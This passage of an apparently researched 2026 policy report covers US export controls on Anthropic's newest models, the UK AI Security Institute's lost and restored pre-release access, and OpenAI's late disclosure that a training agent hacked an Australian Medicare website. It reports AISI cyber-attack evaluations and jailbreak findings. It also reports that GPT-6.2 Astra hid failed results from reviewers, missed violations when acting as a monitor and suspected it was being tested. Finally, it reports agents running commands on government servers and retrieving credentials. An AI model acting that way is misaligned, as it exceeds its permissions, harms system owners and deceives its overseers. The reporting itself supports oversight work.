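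A senior official also blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But a week after the order, President Trump said in an interview that the company had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a threat to national security, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

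Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. The partners it named are all American companies. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. If governments adopted such a scale, allies could at least predict what would trigger another order.

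### Who kept access

The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Techzine reported that it did not explicitly mention the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given that version to roughly 200 organisations. The American companies Cisco and Dragos kept their access, while ENISA learned after the order that its invitation to Project Glasswing was no longer valid.

Constantin argues that the pattern follows the export rule and has nothing to do with merit. But the rule may not fully explain it. If the order did not cover Mythos Preview, it did not stop Anthropic from giving ENISA that version. Anthropic has not explained how it chose. It was negotiating with the Commerce Department at the time and may have thought it unwise to add a foreign agency to the programme.

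### Britain's request for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore British access. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had lost access to their tools without warning. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few can have depended on it heavily. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, was more concerned about defence, noting that the most capable models are now used in drones, anti-drone systems and cybersecurity.

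Britain had a stronger claim to an exemption than most allies because AISI had long tested Anthropic's models, including Fable, but the request failed. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. An administration official told the *New York Post* that exempting any country, even a G7 member, would be "completely illogical", according to a report reposted as Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026).

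The official had a practical point, whether or not he meant it. Anthropic had shut down both models because it could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it could not have identified British users either. It might have managed a list of approved British organisations, like the list of American ones that the Commerce Department allowed two weeks later. But in mid-June officials were already indicating that any relaxation would probably apply worldwide, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

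Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had an unusually mild reaction. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify. The European Commission accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but argued that these should not discriminate against trusted partners, according to Euronews (2026).

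### The "trusted partners" talks at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian, in the French Alps, from 15 to 17 June. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, several delegates talked with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign access and letting them use American frontier models. These partners could be countries or companies, diplomats said in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

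No single government seems to have proposed the scheme. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, led the talks on it and discussed options with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the scheme as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. Partners would have to accept conditions on use and oversight that satisfied Washington.

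Supporters of the scheme appealed to American worries about China, arguing that partners could use the models to build stronger defences against Chinese hacking and that exchanging innovations within a trusted group would help stop China catching up, The National (2026) reported. Al Majalla saw a drawback in the scheme, which would divide Western allies into those with broad access, those with limited access and those with none. The Diffusion Rule had divided allies in much the same way over access to chips the year before.

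On the last day the leaders had lunch with the heads of eleven AI companies, including Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Accounts differ on how directly anyone challenged the order. Macron told reporters he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He welcomed American officials' recognition of the models' danger but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) quotes Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, as saying the suspension "wasn't addressed head-on" at the lunch. Macron may have made his plea in another meeting.

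Most of the conversation turned to common standards for testing models, and Altman called for an international forum to set them. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted a coalition led by the United States, according to NEXTA's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, which cites CNBC. Mensch was wary of both ideas. He warned that whoever owns and enforces the standards can become unassailable in other countries, and that American companies tend to offer to write them at home and export them. Mensch competes with those companies, but the order, issued five days earlier, gave allies reason to take his warning seriously.

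In a joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on the risks of advanced AI. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026). They also agreed to share data and impartial evaluations, use common methods for assessing models, and have an existing G7 group of cyber experts exchange more information, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). These commitments did not give any country access to a model. Diplomats had told Reuters beforehand not to expect a statement on trusted partners.

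Macron expected progress on access within weeks, and the G7 planned a September meeting of ministers to work on standards. No formal scheme for allied access seems to have followed. Allies have instead obtained models one at a time from the companies, as ENISA did in September. US officials soon also applied the term "trusted partners" to the American organisations they allowed to use Mythos 5.

### How the order ended

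Anthropic's negotiators met Commerce Department officials and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in Washington on 15 June. Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. He removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

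A French engineer could therefore use the model at an approved American power company but not at a French one. The department evidently trusted foreigners who worked for approved employers, so nationality was no longer the main test. By the same logic, it could have approved allied organisations too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

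He withdrew the order altogether on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. His letter to the company cited its promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases future ones. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

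Anthropic published its own commitments. It will give American agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also tell the agencies quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its reports on hackers before publication, and provide computing power for government tests. Some of these commitments build on nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The company said it hoped the arrangement could become a template for coordination between countries, but it made no matching promises to any ally.

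Allies had to wait for Mythos 5 even after 30 June. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on extending access to Project Glasswing's foreign members and its remaining American ones.

### The NATO summit in Ankara

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the order ended. According to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, which draws on reporting by Politico, officials expected the closing text to mention AI and cybersecurity only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, NATO's former cyber policy head, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on, and she expected them to discuss this one on the sidelines.

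The US State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, sent nobody. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend, partly to reassure allies that the United States would not alienate them over access to AI models. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, emphasised urgency, arguing that allies could use any capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. That argument was hard to apply to Mythos, because few allies had access to it.

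NATO leaders said in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) that they were "adopting powerful AI models" and developing a shared cloud computing system for war. A State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities". For most allies, that would mean buying models from American companies, and the Commerce Department had just shown that it could cut off foreign access to such models in an evening.

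### Who approves new users

In June, before the Anthropic order ended, the government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office. The Miami Herald reported that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. OpenAI complied but publicly objected to making this the long-term default, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

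In July CNBC reported that the White House was taking over the choice of partners more generally. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the partners for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI those for its similar programme, Daybreak. CNBC's two sources said both lists would now need the government's explicit approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that one source linked the change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched that week.

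A White House official denied this, saying that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The executive order of 2 June also describes its process as voluntary. It lets developers offer a model up to 30 days before release and then help officials choose trusted partners for early access. But when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process.

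A company that has watched Anthropic lose its newest products overnight is unlikely to turn down a voluntary request. This changes whom allies have to persuade. In May the EU could still negotiate with Anthropic or take up OpenAI's offer. If CNBC's sources are right, a European agency that wants early access to an American cyber model now needs both the company and the White House to agree.

Some foreign officials have asked for a role in the decision. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios for *Trump puts allies on notice* that trusted partners should help set the controls, so that countries apply similar standards instead of having something "imposed" on them. In early July the EU had a delegation in the United States to plan regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Its spokesman ruled out bargaining over the EU's own laws.

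### The American case

The administration had good reason to treat these models as dangerous. In a government test, Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours. Even Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that the public record provides a factual basis for concern that foreign military intelligence services would want the models.

Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model, with software built around it, to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets. RUSI cites the case to show that skill and supporting tools matter as much as the newest model. The case also supports the American argument, because it suggests that foreign state hackers can do damage with ordinary online access, without stealing a model's weights. But the group's model was weaker than Fable, so blocking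 foreign access to only the two newest models would not have prevented a similar attack.

Trump told Axios the problem was that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot", and he blamed Europe for falling behind. On this view, a government with the best models has no duty to share them with allies that chose to regulate rather than build. But a lead is only worth protecting in this way if it lasts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on the day of CNBC's report, and it matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that slowing American companies down was "how you lose the AI race".

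The administration can also point to results. The letter worked within five hours, while an ordinary regulation takes months and gives advance notice. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, and American agencies gained a firmer promise of early access and warnings. Kessler told the House hearing that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

The order was also badly matched to the danger. It treated a hospital in Leeds the same way as a Chinese intelligence officer, who might have used a false American identity to get around it. A foreigner could find the flaws that Amazon reported by using Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at companies including Nvidia and Adobe, said in an open letter that the ban was hampering the people who find and patch flaws, while the Chinese model remained freely available.

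### The critics' case

Critics mainly complained that an American official could cut allies off without warning. Few disputed that the models needed safeguards. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the episode showed that Europe and Canada could be put in "an extremely vulnerable position". Carney compared the danger to the financial crisis of 2008, when many institutions had relied on the same flawed models. The shutdown itself did little lasting harm because it ended after 18 days and left older Claude models running. A longer shutdown of models that allies had built into their hospitals or armed forces would be far more serious.

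The damage to trust may last longer than the order did. Cameron Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares it to the reaction to contractor Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. He recalls that President Obama tried to calm Americans by saying that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people abroad. The government later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but distrust remained, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

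The order sent allies a similar message by distinguishing Americans from all foreigners. It also conflicted with the government's trade policy. The Commerce Department was inviting companies to propose AI packages for export until 30 June, the day it withdrew the order. Kerry argues that the government cannot sell American AI to the world while refusing foreigners the best models. Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government switched access on and off.

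Allies continued to cooperate with Washington, however. In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for AI and critical minerals. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere said the attitude he was seeing among governments was to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it gains if governments think this way.

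Several governments are already supporting domestic AI development. Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation breaks down. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, announced plans to help design the country's first fully sovereign frontier model, and Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic developers. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 such projects. Most of these plans are older than the order, which mainly strengthened the case for them. The European Commission had presented its own package for technological independence earlier in June.

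It is doubtful that the money can buy independence. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, according to Stanford University figures cited in *Making China the elephant in the room* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A British or French model would also need chips that fall under American export law. A government with a modest budget might do better to start from an existing open model, and the most popular ones are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, RUSI notes, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

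Singapore chose Qwen before the June order, but the order gave other governments a reason to follow, since no one else can switch off a model they hold themselves. Running Chinese models on its own computers also lets a country use them without trusting China entirely, although it would still have to check them for hidden weaknesses.

Chatham House objects to the order on safety grounds. Until the order ended, the ban also shut out foreign institutes that test AI models. Chatham House thinks this weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared emergency. It also doubts that such restrictions can stop these capabilities from spreading for long.

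Critics also objected to how the government had acted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies, without rules that apply equally to everyone. Some suspected a grudge against Anthropic, which was still in court with the Pentagon over the "supply chain risk" label. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, encouraged this suspicion by boasting after the ban that his department had thrown the company out "forever". The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that the policy went beyond one company, though the government requested those limits rather than ordering them.

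## Britain's lost and restored access to models before release

Britain could not get an exemption from the June order, but its testers still had access to most new American models before release. They lost that access in September 2026 and regained it in October. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Bloomberg, and its April test of Claude Mythos Preview shows why early access matters.

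### The April test of Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview two kinds of task. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. It scored slightly lower when AISI compared it with GPT-5.5, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

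Each of these challenges tests a single skill, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to be attacked. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from initial scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI gave Mythos access to the network, told it to attack and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

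Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was still improving as it neared the token limit, so AISI expects a larger token budget would bring better results. A government that tested Mythos with the 2.5 million tokens used in the Network's 2025 exercise could have badly underestimated its abilities.

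With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and if each attempt independently had a 30 per cent chance of success, three attempts would give the attacker about a two-in-three chance of taking over the network (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66).

A failed attempt might alert security staff in a real company, but AISI's test range had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but that the test could not show how it would perform against well-defended ones.

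Mythos failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck, but no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that AISI is now building harder tests with active defences.

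### What a government can do with an early result

A government can use a result like this to warn people. In April, AISI gave ordinary advice to install security updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep full logs. It also pointed organisations to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre. The advice was useful mainly because it came while Anthropic was limiting Mythos to chosen organisations, which gave British firms some time before criminals could get anything similar. That time was short, since OpenAI had a model of about the same strength by May.

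Ministers can also decide which of their own systems to check first. The test suggested that weakly defended networks were most exposed, and many councils and hospitals have such networks. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots.

Testing before release also helps the developer, which can fix problems before customers or criminals find them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. The same tests are still worth running after release, but attackers may have found the weaknesses by then.

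### September: a model that Britain did not see

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again a single model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says they had the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. Fable 5.1's safeguards let any user search source code for flaws. After several incidents in hacking tests, Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk of the model causing catastrophic harm by acting against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". All of this gave outside testers more reason to examine the model.

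Britain's AISI did not get Anthropic's model before release. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined it, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI research. Two days after the release, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested in advance.

The Financial Times made the gap public in the second week of September. According to its report, as relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and comparable American organisations had received it. The newspaper also reported that unnamed British officials feared American AI companies were turning protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration.

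The government was much calmer in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not explain its decision. Europeans still had some access to its models, since ENISA received the older Mythos 5 that same week.

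British testers could presumably still use Fable 5.1 as ordinary customers, because Anthropic sold it to the public. But its safeguards would have blocked many of the hacking tasks they wanted to try, and any weakness they found would have been in a model the public could already use.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's two unnamed sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to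 either outlet.

Anthropic's announcement said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access, including to international partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. So there is little doubt that AISI was left out, or that Washington had a say in who got Mythos 5.1. The claim that the White House specifically asked for AISI's exclusion rests on the unnamed officials, though they come from both governments and their accounts agree.

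The date of the request is unclear. If it came before 1 September, it would explain why AISI never saw Mythos 5.1, but not why AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same weeks. The senior official told Politico that American review came first "with every new frontier model that comes out". That could still be true of Astra if American agencies finished reviewing it early enough for AISI to test it before the release.

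It is also uncertain which later models the request affected. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover these models. If so, the White House was asking the companies to deny British testers access to models they had already launched.

### The reversal

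The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. The next day Narayan confirmed on the record that AISI would keep testing models before release, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this. He said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Next Web's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

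The evidence is stronger for the reversal than for the request because a named minister vouches for it, though he speaks for the side that benefits. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

Accounts also differ on how many companies were involved. Politico named OpenAI and Anthropic, while *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), drawing on the Telegraph, also lists Google DeepMind, a London-based subsidiary of the American company Alphabet.

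Nobody outside the two governments knows why Washington changed its mind. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, in a story published the evening before his major speech on AI security. Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Reuters saw a general softening in the administration's attitude to safety, because Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

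AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since its release, and by 11 October approved American organisations had been able to use the model for 40 days. The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, but that is only the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's.

### The case for American agencies going first

The senior official gave two reasons for the request: the developers are American companies, and the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The second reason is stronger. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to everyone who runs that software, including the US government. Each additional tester increases the risk that the model's abilities, or a list of the flaws it finds, will leak. Although Britain is a close ally, GCHQ has its own uses for such a list.

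Some in Washington also dislike the idea of foreigners judging American products. President Trump said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led group of safety institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less heavily.

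The security argument does not explain the events of September well. Anthropic began selling Fable 5.1 to the public on the day it released Mythos 5.1, so anyone could pay to use the same underlying model, though with stricter safeguards. If American systems were not ready for 30 or 40 British specialists to see the model, they were probably not ready for the public to use it. The argument is stronger for the weeks before a release and for versions with few safeguards.

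The companies may also be a bigger source of leaks than any tester. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. He obviously sympathizes with his old employer, but a thief who took a model's weights would get far more than a tester who uses the model through the developer's computers.

### The case for a second tester

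British officials can argue that two independent testers find more problems than one does. The 2024 joint test of OpenAI's o1 supports this, since the two institutes got different results on hacking. AISI has also found problems that others missed, including the beginnings of a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In August its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If he is right, putting the American body first lets the tester with less capacity set the schedule. AISI also publishes many of its results, while CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its research by November. Excluding AISI therefore also hurts American companies and hospitals, because a British warning about an American model may be the only government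 warning they can read.

A second tester adds less when it repeats the first one's work. American agencies have classified knowledge about weapons that Britain may lack, so they are probably better at judging weapons risks. Britain's case for access before release is strongest on hacking, safeguards and the behaviour of AI agents, where methods are new and two teams are likely to try different things.

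The two positions are compatible if there is enough time. If American agencies need all 30 days that the June executive order allows before release, and Britain has to wait until they finish, AISI gets no access before release unless the company delays the launch. If the Americans test alongside AISI, or finish in two weeks, both can report to the developer in time. The White House could have protected its head start on the most sensitive findings by asking AISI to delay sharing them, which would have done much less harm than withholding the model.

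### Goodwill, and the proposals to replace it

AISI lost its access without any publicly known breach of law or contract. The episode showed that this access depends on the White House's goodwill as well as the companies'. A company forced to choose between its own government and a foreign testing body will nearly always choose its government, particularly after what happened to Anthropic in June.

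Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could require models to be tested before they are sold in Britain. Companies would then have a reason to comply, and they could tell Washington that they had no choice.

But such a law would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It could have covered Fable 5.1, although Anthropic might then have delayed the British release instead of handing the model over. And if Washington turned its request into an order, a company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market. Compulsory testing could also make AISI look like a regulator, and companies' wariness of regulators seems to have slowed the EU's access to Mythos.

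On the day Narayan announced the restored access, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It proposed to work with industry on good practice that could later become formal technical standards. It also listed its American counterpart among the partners it has learned from, under the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI.

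Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to support the British companies that check AI systems for customers, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI could develop its testing software, Inspect, into the industry's standard tool and help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. Britain's accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet those requirements. They also see AISI as a possible "honest broker" between the United States and China on technical subjects, such as how to verify that developers keep agreements.

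These are sensible uses of AISI's staff, and the White House could not easily stop them. But they would not replace the access Britain lost in September, because a certified British firm can check a hospital's AI system thoroughly and still know nothing about a model due out next month. McBride is more pessimistic about the institute itself and called any British AI strategy that relies on it beyond the next two years "unserious".

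### The letter of 29 November

As part of Britain's wider response, Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told the UN in September that Britain would work towards standards for the secure and open development of the most capable models. On 30 November, at his request, AISI published a letter to him, dated the day before, from Henry de Zoete and its research director, Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

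The two directors were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human involvement, and thought it had come much closer in recent months. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

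Some of their evidence came from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI estimated that its research agents' use in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding pay in shares. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives these figures and the results of AISI's own evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

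AISI found that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them, and in 51 per cent when it could also read a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This is worrying for anyone who plans to have AI systems supervise one another. The model suspected it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, so it may have behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere.

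The evaluation also suggests that AISI's access to OpenAI's models had resumed in practice, although AISI could have run these tests after the release. An outside body that sells no products can publish such findings without weighing the effect on its revenue. But the directors' warning would carry less weight if AISI could examine models only after their release.

### The offer to other countries and the Manchester Compact

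Burnham presented the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He said he was opening AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries to help make frontier models safe. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the government's latest budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

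The offer could help governments that have few testers of their own. AISI can teach its methods, run tests on open models and explain what its results mean, much as it already does with the Network and under October's agreement with Canada. But AISI sees unreleased American models only on terms that the developers and Washington accept, so a country that relied on Britain for early warning would depend on the same access that Britain lost in September.

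Burnham also wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

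The guardrail on independent checks is the most relevant to AISI's problem. If the United States accepted it, American officials would find it harder to justify denying outside testers access to models, though they could still argue that American experts were independent enough. A G20 agreement would probably not be legally binding, but companies and allies could cite it when a government asked for models to be withheld.

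American support is doubtful. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and he presided over a self-regulation pledge by AI companies called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Britain itself refused to sign the 2025 Paris declaration, partly for its lack of practical clarity. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which should show whether Britain's proposals are clearer. Burnham will host the leaders' summit in November 2027, but he told the MPs that the world could not wait that long to act.

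## OpenAI's late notice to Australia of a breach by its agent

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. Australia's complaint was about a company, whereas Britain had lost early access to models because the White House asked for it. Australia has a defence treaty with the United States and belongs to the Five Eyes pact, but those agreements bind governments, not private companies such as OpenAI.

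### What the agent did

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI had asked the model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it had trouble finding the figure.

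The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into a website where Services Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament, puts the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time. Most accounts give the US date, 18 June.

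The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It ran commands, read internal files and settings, and wrote files to the server. It also took aggregate statistics that do not identify patients. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

In its first notice to Australia, an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Its statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, but the difference matters to whoever is repairing the server, because an intruder with working credentials can sometimes return after the original vulnerability is fixed.

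OpenAI's models also touched three other government sites:

- At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, a model used a public mapping tool, which returned configuration details and operating logs as well as statistics.
- At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and survey totals. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible.
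- At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents' attempts to get past access controls failed, and what they downloaded appears to have been public.

Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, described these three systems as potentially compromised. According to OpenAI, only the Medicare site was clearly broken into. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) called that break-in the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

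### Why Canberra heard in September

OpenAI did not notice the breach when it happened. After another of its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company began searching billions of earlier training and testing runs for similar cases. The table gives the main dates in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare site | 0 |
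| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
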